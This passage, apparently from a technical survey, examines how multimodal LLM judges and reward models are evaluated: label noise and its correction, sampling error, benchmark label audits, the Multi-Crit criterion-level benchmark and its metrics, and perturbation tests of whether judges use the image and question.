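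### How wrong labels change a judge's score

The formula for a judge's agreement with GPT-4o's labels works for labels from any source, as long as the errors are independent. If the judge's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, it becomes:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels in a pairwise dataset are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%. A judge that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, assuming its errors are independent of the label errors, because it matches the label when both are right (81% of pairs) and when both are wrong (1%).

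| True accuracy | 2% of labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 62.0% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 74.0% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

Label errors barely change the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 65% of the time, but they lower a very accurate judge's score by almost the full error rate. A benchmark with 5% wrong labels may therefore have been good enough for the judges of 2024 and still be too noisy for much better ones. The errors don't change the ranking of judges, but they shrink the gaps between them to $1-2e$ of their true size, where $e$ is the share of wrong labels. With 10% wrong labels, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 8.

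If we know $e$, we can undo the distortion:

$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy}-e}{1-2e}$$

However, this correction fails when the judge shares the labellers' mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of all pairs on which both the judge and the label are wrong. The judge is then right but marked wrong on $e-s$ of the pairs, and wrong but marked right on $s$, so

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a-e+2s$$

Independent errors are the special case $s = (1-a)e$. With 10% wrong labels, three judges could score as follows:

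| Judge | True accuracy | Wrong labels it matches | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 95% | 5% of them | 86% |
| Never makes the labellers' mistakes | 90% | None | 80% |
| Makes all the labellers' mistakes, plus some of its own | 85% | All of them | 95% |

The worst judge ranks first by 9 points. The correction above would raise its score from 95% to 106%, which is impossible, so something must be wrong. The problem would be harder to notice if the corrected estimate were below 100%. A very high score can also be suspicious. If 5% of labels are wrong and a judge matches 98% of all labels, it must match at least three fifths of the wrong ones.

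### When disagreement is not error

All these calculations assume that each pair has a true answer. The parking example has one, because Response B misreads the sign and anyone who prefers it for accuracy has made a mistake. But suppose two descriptions of a painting are both accurate, and 60% of people prefer the detailed one while 40% prefer the short one. The formula for independent errors would give an error rate of 40%, even though neither group has made a mistake.

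Adding labellers makes the label more stable but no more correct. If 60% of users prefer the detailed description, a majority vote of three labellers picks it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 picks it 98% of the time. A judge that always matches the larger group will still disagree with 40% of individual users.

Jin and colleagues criticise fixed preference pairs for missing this diversity of personal preferences. Their benchmark states a criterion, such as "detail" or "brevity", so that people with different tastes can agree on which output meets it better. They may still disagree about whether detail or brevity matters more.

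The reliability of a label can also vary by dimension. In *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026) estimated how strongly each training example affects what the model learns about that same example, which often reveals wrong labels. Examples that looked suspicious on visual quality often looked fine on the amount of motion, and vice versa. The measure also picks out examples that are difficult but correctly labeled, so it isn't an error rate. But if labels behave like this, dropping a whole pair because people disagree about one aspect discards good labels on the others.

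### What disappears with the contested pairs

Developers drop contested pairs and ties because their labels are essentially arbitrary, and marking a judge wrong for disagreeing with them would be unfair. The remaining labels are cleaner, but reported agreement then covers only the pairs that people found easy to agree on.

As an extreme case, suppose three people label 1,000 pairs by flipping coins, and the developers keep only the unanimous pairs. About 250 pairs would remain, with 100% agreement, even though the labels are random. A new labeller would match them about half the time.

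Real annotators agree much more often than coin flips would, but selecting pairs still raises their measured agreement. Hu and colleagues report 95.6% agreement, excluding ties, on the generation pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, but they measured it only on the roughly half of the pairs that they kept. If annotators agreed on 65% of the dropped pairs, an invented but plausible figure, agreement on all the pairs would be about 80%. Agreement in ordinary use would presumably be higher than that, because screening had already removed the easiest pairs.

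A better check would have new annotators label a random sample of the kept pairs, because the selection would not inflate their agreement with the published labels. Having the same annotators label a sample of unfiltered pairs would show how often users disagree in practice.

Because the filter removes nearly tied pairs, the benchmark also can't show whether a judge would declare a tie or confidently pick the longer response. Many such pairs will come up in use. Developers could keep contested pairs in a separate set and publish the votes, so that a judge can be scored on how often it agrees with a randomly chosen labeller. If two of three people chose A, a judge that chooses A would agree two thirds of the time, and one that chooses B would agree a third of the time.

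### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a score depends on which pairs happened to be in the benchmark. For a judge with accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

on either side. GPT-4o scored 65.4% on the 1,250 pairs of VL-RewardBench, which gives a margin of about 2.6 points. Its accuracy on similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 68%. The 183 general pairs alone have a margin of about 7 points.

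The margin for the difference between two judges is larger, about 3.7 points if both score around 65% and we treat their results as independent. This affects the comparison between a reward model and GPT-4o in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The reward model led by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, or 3.6 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Separating the two at two standard errors would take 13 times as many pairs on Multimodal RewardBench, where their scores were very close, and 3.5 times as many on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

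Results for individual pairs can make such comparisons much more precise, because both judges face the same questions. Suppose one judge leads by 3 points on 1,250 pairs, and on only 10% of the pairs is one judge right and the other wrong. The leader is then right on about 81 of those 125 pairs, and the other judge on about 44. The margin of error on the difference is 1.7 points, so the lead is clear, although the overall scores alone would leave it in doubt.

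Hu and colleagues show each pair to the judge in both orders and count the two verdicts as independent data points, which can make the margin of error look too small. For a judge that scores 70% on 1,000 pairs, counting 2,000 independent verdicts gives a margin of 2.0 percentage points. If the judge nearly always gives the same verdict in both orders, the second verdict adds almost no information, and the correct margin is close to 2.8 points.

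More pairs reduce sampling error but not label error. If 10% of labels are wrong and those errors are independent of the judge's, a judge that is right 90% of the time will score 82% however large the benchmark is. Correcting for the wrong labels also widens the confidence interval, because the formula divides by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the label error rate, so a margin of 2.6 points becomes 3.3.

### Audits of published labels

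A search found no published audit that relabels a random sample of a multimodal preference benchmark and reports what share of the original labels were wrong.

The closest work found concerns image generation. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, noticed mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, so they had three experts relabel it and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. The same judge scored 74.1% on the original set and 84.5% on the verified one.

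If random label errors explained all of this 10-point rise, the formula above would imply that 15% of the original labels were wrong. The real error rate is likely to be lower, because the experts' unanimity rule also removed pairs on which reasonable people differ, and the labels on those pairs are probably harder for a judge to match.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong labels in text benchmarks without relabelling everything by hand. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Stronger models normally match a label more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often, the label may be wrong.

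To test this, they describe the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the label on an item with the curve

$$f+(d-f)\,\sigma(k(\theta-b))$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty, $k$ the steepness, $f$ the floor and $d$ the ceiling. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1. They fit the curve once with a ceiling of 1, so that it rises with ability, and once with a ceiling of 0, so that it falls. If the falling curve fits better, they flag the item.

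This flagged 874 items, or about 5% of those they fitted. The rate was 6.6% on the four preference benchmarks and 0.5% on the three multiple-choice ones. GPT-5.4, drawing on the judgments of several strong models, rated 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or too subjective to have one right answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Strong models also produced the flags, so this confirmation is not fully independent. Land and Bikel inspected the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 identified many errors correctly, but sometimes rated a label as correct when the item was subjective.

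The highest rate, 32%, was in the hard chat subset of RM-Bench, where a concise correct response is paired with a detailed one that contains a planted error. Land and Bikel suggest that the concise response may leave out so much that the detailed one is better despite its error. A low score on this subset therefore doesn't necessarily mean that style misled the judge.

They also found that one judge, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, seems to share the labels' errors. On preference items with strong signs of a wrong label, it matched the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. On a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, that 40-point gap would add 2 points to its score. Its training data may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The responses alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

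The same method could help find wrong labels in image benchmarks if developers published each judge's verdict on every pair. But it would also flag a correct label when most strong models make the same mistake, such as misreading a small sign, so people would still have to look at the image.

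## Asking for a separate verdict on each criterion

In the parking example, an overall label can't show whether a judge would switch to Response B if asked only about clarity. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, built a benchmark to test whether judges make this kind of switch. The judge gets one criterion (their word for an aspect) at a time and is told to ignore everything else. In most items, the human labels favour one response on some criteria and the other on the rest.

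### The criteria

Xiong and colleagues surveyed the criteria in earlier judge benchmarks and refined them into two lists of five criteria. One list is for open-ended answers, such as captions and replies to users' questions. The other is for reasoning about maths, science, code and visual puzzles, where questions have known answers. The label counts below are calculated from the published percentages and add up to the reported totals of 1,000 and 425.

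| Criterion | What the better response does | Labels | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-ended* | | | |
| Completeness | Covers the whole request and the relevant parts of the image | 226 | 76.1% (o4-mini) |
| Visual grounding | Refers to details one can see | 224 | 74.6% (three judges) |
| No hallucination | Makes no unsupported claims | 181 | 75.7% (GPT-5) |
| Expressiveness | Is original, or expert where the task is analytical | 193 | 76.2% (GPT-4o) |
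| Clarity | Is fluent and well organised | 176 | 68.8% (GPT-5 and o3) |
| *Reasoning* | | | |
| Visual grounding | Uses the important parts of the image in the argument | 81 | 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Logic | Has no gaps or contradictions | 86 | 75.6% (o4-mini) |
| No hallucination | Makes no false claims along the way | 58 | 84.2% (o3) |
| Exploration | Considers alternatives and checks itself | 91 | 84.6% (o3) |
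| Efficiency | Wastes no words | 109 | 88.1% (o4-mini) |

No judge leads on every criterion. Each criterion has 58 to 226 labels, so the margins of error are about 6 to 10 points, and many of the individual leads could be due to chance.

### How 3,538 pairs became 425 items

The questions and images come from eight existing sources, including WildVision and MathVerse. Eleven models wrote candidate responses, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 down to open models with 7 billion parameters. Some pairs combine two models. For the others, Xiong and colleagues sampled five responses from one model and kept the two that a text-similarity measure placed furthest apart. This gave 3,538 pairs, which went through three filters:

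1. The lengths had to be similar, with a ratio mostly between 0.7 and 1.4.
2. On reasoning questions, GPT-4o-mini checked the answers, and a pair stayed only if both responses were right or both were wrong.
3. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged overall quality, and pairs on which all three agreed were out.

The second filter reverses the one in Multimodal RewardBench, where every maths pair had one right and one wrong answer. Here a judge gains nothing by solving the problem and checking the final answers. The third filter puts the three screening judges at some disadvantage, though probably a small one, because they screened on overall quality and the test covers individual criteria.

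Nine doctoral students in computer science labelled the remaining 707 pairs, with three students per pair. They judged one criterion at a time, chose a response or a tie (under 10% of cases), and wrote a short reason. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.718 on open-ended answers and 0.805 on reasoning. The work took 289 hours. If three students judged each pair on all five criteria, they spent about 1.6 minutes per verdict, which is fast for comparing two answers of around 160 words against an image and explaining the choice.

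A label survived if all three students chose the same response, or if two did and the third saw a tie. The project leads then read the reasons, discarded inconsistent samples, and favored pairs whose labels conflict. The final set has 425 items and 1,425 labels, or about 3.4 criteria per item. At least one conflict occurs in 206 of the 299 open-ended items and 109 of the 126 reasoning items. Because the leads favored conflicting pairs, these shares don't measure how often criteria conflict in ordinary use.

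### Three measures and one worked item

One item asks what an image shows. In the image, a bottle pours beer onto the ground, and two women sit in the puddle as if it were a swimming pool. The annotators preferred Response A on hallucination and expressiveness, and Response B on completeness and clarity. Pairing each criterion on which they preferred A with each on which they preferred B gives four conflicting pairs.

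Let $y_{x,c}$ be the label for item $x$ on criterion $c$, and $v_{x,c}$ the judge's verdict. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

Pluralistic accuracy is the share of items on which the judge gets every criterion right:

$$\text{PAcc} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\left[v_{x,c}=y_{x,c}\ \text{for every criterion } c \text{ of } x\right]$$

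The other two measures use only the items with a conflict, $X^*$. Let $P_x$ be the conflicting pairs of criteria in item $x$. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of these items on which the judge gives opposite verdicts for at least one conflicting pair:

$$\text{TOS} = \frac{1}{|X^*|}\sum_{x \in X^*} \mathbb{1}\left[v_{x,c}\neq v_{x,d}\ \text{for some } (c,d)\in P_x\right]$$

Conflict matching is the share of all conflicting pairs on which the judge gets both sides right:

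$$\text{CMR} = \frac{\sum_{x \in X^*}\sum_{(c,d)\in P_x} \mathbb{1}\left[v_{x,c}=y_{x,c}\ \text{and}\ v_{x,d}=y_{x,d}\right]}{\sum_{x \in X^*}|P_x|}$$

Four invented judges would score as follows on the beer picture:

| Completeness (label B) | Hallucination (label A) | Expressiveness (label A) | Clarity (label B) | All right? | Trade-off noticed? | Conflicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
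| B | A | A | B | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| B | A | B | B | No | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| B | B | B | B | No | No | 0 of 4 |
| A | B | B | A | No | Yes | 0 of 4 |

The last judge gets every criterion wrong and still receives full credit for detecting the trade-off. Any judge that gives a mixture of verdicts receives that credit, because its verdicts must differ on at least one conflicting pair. If every criterion labelled A got the same verdict as every criterion labelled B, all the verdicts would be identical.

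### What a judge with no skill would score

Flipping a coin for each criterion gets all $K$ criteria of an item right with probability $1/2^K$, which is 12.5% for three criteria, 6.25% for four, and about 10% for the mix in Multi-Crit. It matches 25% of conflicts. It also produces mixed verdicts with probability $1-2^{1-K}$, so on an item with three criteria it would be counted as detecting the trade-off 75% of the time.

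A judge that picks one winner and repeats it for every criterion scores zero on both conflict measures. It can still reach 31.1% pluralistic accuracy on the open-ended items if it picks the right winner on the 93 of 299 that have no conflict. On the reasoning items, where only 17 of 126 have no conflict, it can reach 13.5%.

The third useful baseline is a judge whose errors on different criteria are independent. If its accuracy on each criterion is $a$, it gets all $K$ criteria of an item right with probability $a^K$ and matches a conflict with probability $a^2$. At o4-mini's average accuracy of 69.67% on the open-ended criteria, these probabilities are about 30% and 49%. At its 80.85% accuracy on the reasoning criteria, they are about 49% and 65%.

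Xiong and colleagues tested 25 models. This table puts some of them next to the baselines, with the baseline figures for trade-off sensitivity worked out for items with three criteria:

| Judge | Open-ended PAcc | TOS | CMR | Reasoning PAcc | TOS | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 10 | 75 | 25 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| One winner for every criterion, at best | 31 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
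| Independent errors, o4-mini's accuracy | 30 | 79 | 49 | 49 | 85 | 65 |
| o4-mini | 32.78 | 64.56 | 43.11 | 53.17 | 83.49 | 65.84 |
| GPT-5 | 29.77 | 62.62 | 38.52 | 45.24 | 78.90 | 56.58 |
| GPT-4o | 31.44 | 66.02 | 44.91 | 41.27 | 84.40 | 55.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.77 | 64.08 | 42.32 | 36.51 | 83.49 | 51.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.76 | 66.50 | 37.92 | 41.27 | 75.93 | 52.33 |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open) | 30.43 | 64.08 | 33.73 | 37.30 | 75.23 | 47.69 |
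| MiMo-VL-7B (open) | 29.10 | 65.53 | 39.52 | 37.30 | 71.56 | 41.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 9.41 | 36.14 | 17.28 | 16.67 | 66.06 | 25.62 |
| UnifiedReward (trained judge) | 18.06 | 16.50 | 8.38 | 11.90 | 22.02 | 13.17 |

### Reading the scores

The best pluralistic accuracy on open-ended answers is only 32.78%, mostly because a judge has to be right on every criterion for an item to count. A judge that is right 70% of the time on each of three or four criteria would fail on at least about two items in three. Xiong and colleagues, however, take the low score as a sign that judging on several criteria is very hard.

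A person would do much better than o4-mini. If both verdicts are equally common and errors are independent, a kappa of 0.718 means that each annotator is wrong 7.6% of the time, and 0.805 means 5.1%. By the same multiplication, one annotator would get about 77% of the open-ended items and 84% of the reasoning items completely right. These are rough estimates, but the gap between them and o4-mini's 33% and 53% is far too large for the assumptions to explain.

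On reasoning, o4-mini's scores on all three measures are close to those of a judge with independent errors. On open-ended answers, its pluralistic accuracy is slightly above that baseline, while its conflict matching is 5 points below and its trade-off sensitivity about 14 points below. A general preference for one response would have this effect, because it makes the verdicts more alike, which helps when the labels agree and hurts when they conflict. (Accuracy on the conflicting items alone could also be lower for some other reason, and the paper doesn't report it.)

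Researchers who study human ratings call this a halo effect. Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because the qualities being scored may themselves be correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes this about writers' abilities in an audit of automated essay scoring. Conflicting human labels avoid this problem. If people found Response A more accurate and Response B clearer, the true quality of the responses can't explain why a judge prefers B on both criteria.

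Trade-off sensitivity is the weakest of the three measures. None of the 25 judges reaches 75% on the open-ended items, and picking verdicts by coin flip would probably have scored higher than all of them. A low value is useful for spotting a judge that repeats the same verdict across criteria, but a high value doesn't show that a judge is good, since random verdicts can also score high.

UnifiedReward shows why a benchmark needs more than one of these metrics. This reward model is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and training nearly doubled its pluralistic accuracy on open-ended items, from 9.41% to 18.06%, but halved the rate at which it matches conflicts, to 8.38% (42 of 501). It gives mixed verdicts on only 34 of the 206 items with a conflict. Those items have an average of 2.4 conflicting pairs each, so 42 matches are enough for about 17 completely correct items. The model got 54 items completely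 right, so roughly 37 of those probably had no conflict. It has learned to pick an overall winner more reliably, but it usually favors that winner on every criterion.

### Why reasoning looks easier

Xiong and colleagues attribute the higher scores on reasoning to clearer, more objective criteria, which is plausible because people also agree more on these items. The choice of criteria matters too, since efficiency is on one side of 180 of the 281 conflicts in the reasoning items, and 69 of those set it against exploration. A response that explores alternatives is nearly always less concise, so to get those 69 conflicts right, a judge mainly has to know that the longer solution explores more and the shorter one is more efficient.

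Efficiency is also the easiest criterion for o4-mini, at 88%. Without it, the model's average accuracy on reasoning falls only from 80.9% to 79.0%, still well above its open-ended average. So efficiency explains little of the difference in accuracy between reasoning and open-ended tasks, although it strongly affects conflict matching.

Hallucination plays a similar role on open-ended answers. It is involved in 245 of the 501 conflicts, mostly against completeness, expressiveness and visual grounding. A richer description has more chances to include errors. In one item, a storyteller for the blind has to describe a comic panel. One response wins on visual grounding because it mentions the characters' clothes and hair, but loses on hallucination because it gets the shirt colours wrong.

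This suggests an easy-to-run baseline that picks the longer response on every criterion except efficiency and hallucination, and the shorter one on those two. The length filter leaves differences of up to about 40%, so this baseline might match a good share of the conflicts using length alone. Until someone reports its score, we can't tell how much better the judges are at matching conflicts, if at all.

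### Open and proprietary models

The gap between open and proprietary models depends on the task. On open-ended items, InternVL3.5-38B gets 91 of 299 completely right and o4-mini gets 98, a difference well within the margin of error. Several open models are ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On reasoning, o4-mini leads by 16 points, or 20 of 126 items.

Xiong and colleagues argue that open models are especially weak on conflicts. InternVL3.5-38B scores 9.4 points below o4-mini on conflict matching for open-ended items and 18.1 points below for reasoning, while its average accuracy is only about 5 and 11 points lower. But matching a conflict takes two correct verdicts, so the gap in conflict matching should be larger than the gap in accuracy. If errors were independent, the accuracy gaps alone would produce conflict-matching gaps of 6 and 17 points. That leaves 3 points on open-ended items and 1 on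 reasoning for any special weakness. MiMo-VL-7B, a much smaller open model, is also less than 4 points behind o4-mini on open-ended conflicts.

The main comparison is a little unfair to one open family as well. It includes Qwen3-VL-8B in the version that answers without first writing out its reasoning. An additional test in the same paper compares it with the version that does:

| Judge | Open-ended PAcc | CMR | Reasoning PAcc | CMR |
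|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without reasoning | 18.39 | 18.36 | 16.67 | 19.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 24.75 | 37.33 | 38.89 | 51.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, without reasoning | 30.43 | 40.32 | 39.68 | 48.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning | 29.10 | 40.12 | 43.65 | 53.38 |

The small model improves greatly, while the large one improves only on reasoning items, where it overtakes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in pluralistic accuracy. Reasoning doesn't always help, however. Three models trained with reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and charts were less sensitive to trade-offs than their common base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning training helps a judge only when it is broad. This is only a guess, because the two groups of models differ in base model and in much else about their training.

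### The mixed effect of training a judge

One would expect models trained specifically as judges to do well here. Four of the 25 are of this kind, and none improves consistently on its base model:

| Model | Open-ended PAcc | CMR | Average accuracy | Reasoning PAcc | CMR | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 9.41 | 17.28 | 54.39 | 16.67 | 25.62 | 55.34 |
| R1-Reward | 17.73 | 20.36 | 55.83 | 19.05 | 24.56 | 54.50 |
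| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 18.39 | 17.96 | 55.74 | 16.67 | 16.37 | 53.18 |
| UnifiedReward | 18.06 | 8.38 | 55.17 | 11.90 | 13.17 | 59.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (base) | 11.46 | 12.77 | 50.61 | 9.52 | 17.08 | 44.70 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 11.70 | 14.17 | 45.69 | 13.49 | 22.42 | 47.22 |

All four models match fewer conflicts than random guessing would. The three trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B get many more open-ended items completely right than their base model, but their average accuracy hardly changes. More uniform verdicts across criteria would produce this combination, as they clearly do for UnifiedReward.

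The one consistent benefit Xiong and colleagues see is in visual grounding, where all three judges trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B improve in both parts of the benchmark. The gains look smaller as counts than as percentages. On the open-ended items, UnifiedReward gains about one correct verdict out of 224. On the reasoning items, the three judges gain 5, 9 and 14 verdicts out of 81. R1-Reward's improvement of 9 to 11 points in both parts is the most convincing. The trained judges also received a prompt adapted to their training format, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

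Xiong and colleagues blame training on overall preferences. This fits UnifiedReward's results but is harder to reconcile with LLaVA-Critic's. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe its training data in *LLaVA-Critic* as covering diverse evaluation criteria and scenarios, yet the model scores 29.8% on open-ended hallucination, far below chance and 13 points below its base model. A judge that is wrong that often must be using a cue that favors the wrong answer. Since hallucination so often conflicts with completeness, a preference for fuller answers would be enough to explain the score.

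A model trained on labels for separate criteria can still predict them from a general impression of quality if one response in each pair wins on nearly every criterion. Conflicting labels on the same pair would remove this shortcut, which is presumably why Xiong and colleagues call for criterion-aware training.

Some evidence for such training comes from other kinds of output. *Themis* (2026) describes reward models for code. About 65% of the training examples state one criterion, 20% list all of them, and 15% state none. The paper reports that with this mix, the models separate preferences on different criteria without a special module for each. For image generation, *DyCoRM* (2026) reports that a judge trained to take criteria into account beats existing judges on single criteria, on several criteria and overall. However, its developers built the test set themselves, and the older reward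 models in the comparison weren't designed to take a criterion, so it had to go into the image prompt.

For judges of text about images, results on overall labels can't show whether a verdict on one criterion reflects that criterion. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the full version of VL-MDR, the reward model with 21 dimensions, scores 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 31.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VL-MDR is much better at picking the better response, but the score doesn't show whether its verdict on object counting is about object counting. The judge in *Rationale Matters* (2026) has the same limitation for anyone who sees only its output, since it reads a whole rubric and then outputs a single choice.

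### One request for all criteria

Separate verdicts require many more requests. Multi-Crit takes 1,425 requests if the judge handles one criterion at a time and 425 if it handles all of an item's criteria together. Developers who use separate requests do so mainly to avoid halo effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for instance, makes one criterion at a time its main setting for this reason.

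Xiong and colleagues tested four judges both ways. In the combined version, the prompt told the judge to treat each criterion independently. The arrows lead from separate requests to a single combined one:

| Judge | Open-ended PAcc | CMR | Reasoning PAcc | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.4 → 30.1 | 44.9 → 26.4 | 41.3 → 34.1 | 55.2 → 34.5 |
| GPT-5 | 29.8 → 34.8 | 38.5 → 43.5 | 45.2 → 47.6 | 56.6 → 61.6 |
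| o4-mini | 32.8 → 36.8 | 43.1 → 40.1 | 53.2 → 45.2 | 65.8 → 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8 → 32.1 | 37.9 → 41.1 | 41.3 → 35.7 | 52.3 → 40.2 |

GPT-4o does much worse on conflicts when it judges all the criteria at once, though its open-ended pluralistic accuracy barely changes. Trade-off sensitivity falls in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper attributes these drops to models writing their verdicts one after another, so that earlier verdicts influence later ones.

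In one example, the user asks for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket, along with his hair colour and style. The first response says "30s" but adds an unsupported remark about early 20th-century fashion. The second sticks to the image but says "late 30s to early 40s", which spans two brackets. When o4-mini judges each criterion in a separate request, it correctly prefers the first response on completeness and the second on hallucination. When it judges both criteria in one request, it prefers the first response on both, and counts the second response's bracket mistake again as if it were a factual error.

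GPT-5 is the exception, and does better with combined requests on both parts of the benchmark. Seeing the whole list may help a strong judge understand which aspects of an output are covered by other criteria. Because separate requests aren't better for every judge, a developer has to test both.

### What majority voting gains

Xiong and colleagues also ran each judge several times and took a majority vote on every criterion. This raised o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy from 32.78% to 37.12% on open-ended answers and from 53.17% to 57.94% on reasoning. GPT-4o improved by similar amounts, while the results for other models were inconsistent.

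For o4-mini, the gains are 13 of 299 items and 6 of 126. They are probably real, since voting removes random variation between runs and has no obvious way to hurt a judge that is usually right. But the analysis covers only pluralistic accuracy. A single combined request raised o4-mini's open-ended score by almost as much, to 36.8%, while its conflict matching got worse. Without the conflict scores for voting, we can't tell whether the extra runs made the judge better at following criteria.

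Voting also can't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, and even different models share many. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a text classification task, where the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

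All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item in the whole set. Repeated runs of a single model presumably share even more mistakes.

### Do the best judges track human agreement?

For each criterion, Xiong and colleagues compared the highest accuracy of any proprietary judge with the kappa between annotators. The two correlate at 0.73, compared with 0.36 for open models. They conclude that proprietary judges are approaching a limit set by human agreement, and open ones aren't.

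The analysis leaves out efficiency as too dependent on length, so it has nine points. With so few, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.94 for the first correlation and from about −0.40 to 0.83 for the second. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

The 0.73 also has a simpler explanation. Four of the nine points are reasoning criteria, on which both judges and people did better. If we replace kappa with a variable that is 1 for reasoning criteria and 0 for open-ended ones, the correlation with the top accuracies is still 0.71. The original correlation may therefore reflect little more than the reasoning items being easier for everyone.

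A correlation wouldn't show that judges are near the human limit, because it would be just as high if every judge were 20 points worse than people on every criterion. A single annotator is an estimated 92 to 95% accurate on each criterion, while the best judge's averages are 70% and 81%.

### Newer judges and ties

A search found no published Multi-Crit scores for models released in 2026. The figures above are for 2025 judges, and newer ones may well do better.

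The closest results for 2026 models come from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning with an easier judging task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash graded five models' answers against rubrics with reference answers. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 95.8% to 97.2% of the criteria, and all three judges ranked the five models in the same order. The reference answers remove most of the difficulty that Multi-Crit tests, because the judge no longer has to decide what the image shows or how to separate accuracy from expressiveness. The judges' agreement also doesn't show that they were accurate, since they could share errors.

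Like many image benchmarks, Multi-Crit has no ties in its final labels. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a text benchmark with five criteria in seven languages, keeps ties. A baseline that always gives the most common label (mostly "tie" for safety and truthfulness) reaches 66.0% accuracy, and only one of twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beats it. On safety in Yoruba, three of the judges score 6% because they almost always pick a winner.

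The same benchmark also tested three wordings of the prompt, and a single judge ranked first under all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. Multi-Crit's main ranking uses one template for nearly all its judges, and the best open-ended scores are only a few items apart, so a different wording could easily change the order.

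## Testing whether judges use the image and the question

A judge that always picks the longer, more polished or more detailed response can match many preference labels without using the image. Researchers can't detect this from accuracy alone, so they run perturbation tests, changing one input in a known way and checking whether the judge reacts as it should.

### Swapping the two responses

The simplest perturbation is to swap the order of the two responses, as Hong and colleagues did to check how stable GPT-4o's verdicts were. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict after the swap. Across FRABench's task types, it ranged from 19.6% to 62.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 75.7% to 86.0% for GPT-4o.

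When the two responses are swapped, a judge that chooses between them at random would keep 50% of its verdicts, or 33% if it could also choose a tie. A judge that always picks the first response would keep none. Qwen2-VL-7B keeps 19.6%, which is worse than random and means it strongly favours one position.

Low consistency also limits accuracy. If there are no ties, a judge that changes its verdict after the swap is right once and wrong once on that pair. With consistency $c$, its accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed

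$$c+\frac{1-c}{2}=\frac{1+c}{2}$$

This is 60% for a consistency of 20% and 93% for a consistency of 86%.

High position consistency does not show that a judge uses the image. A judge that always picks the longer response, or always picks the worse one, has a position consistency of 100%. Testing whether the image affects the verdict requires changing the image.

### Changing one input at a time

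*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) used nine perturbations to test whether judges use the image and the question. The images came from 29 existing benchmarks and included charts, tables, app screens, medical scans and exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new questions for each image. Twelve annotators then chose the best of the three and rejected it if it could be answered without the image. Three models of different strength wrote the responses.

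The judge scores each response from 1 to 10, first with the original inputs and then with one perturbation. The response itself stays the same. The benchmark has 1,804 samples, or about 200 for each perturbation:

| Perturbation | What the score should do | Mean result over all judges |
|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | Fall | 0.287 |
| Question deleted | Fall | 0.317 |
| Black image and question deleted | Fall | 0.547 |
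| Question taken from another sample | Fall | 0.976 |
| Image taken from another sample | Fall | 0.516 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | Stay | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | Stay | 0.905 |
| Image rotated, mirrored, recoloured or similar | Stay | 0.835 |
| Keyword or question printed on the image | Stay | 0.874 |

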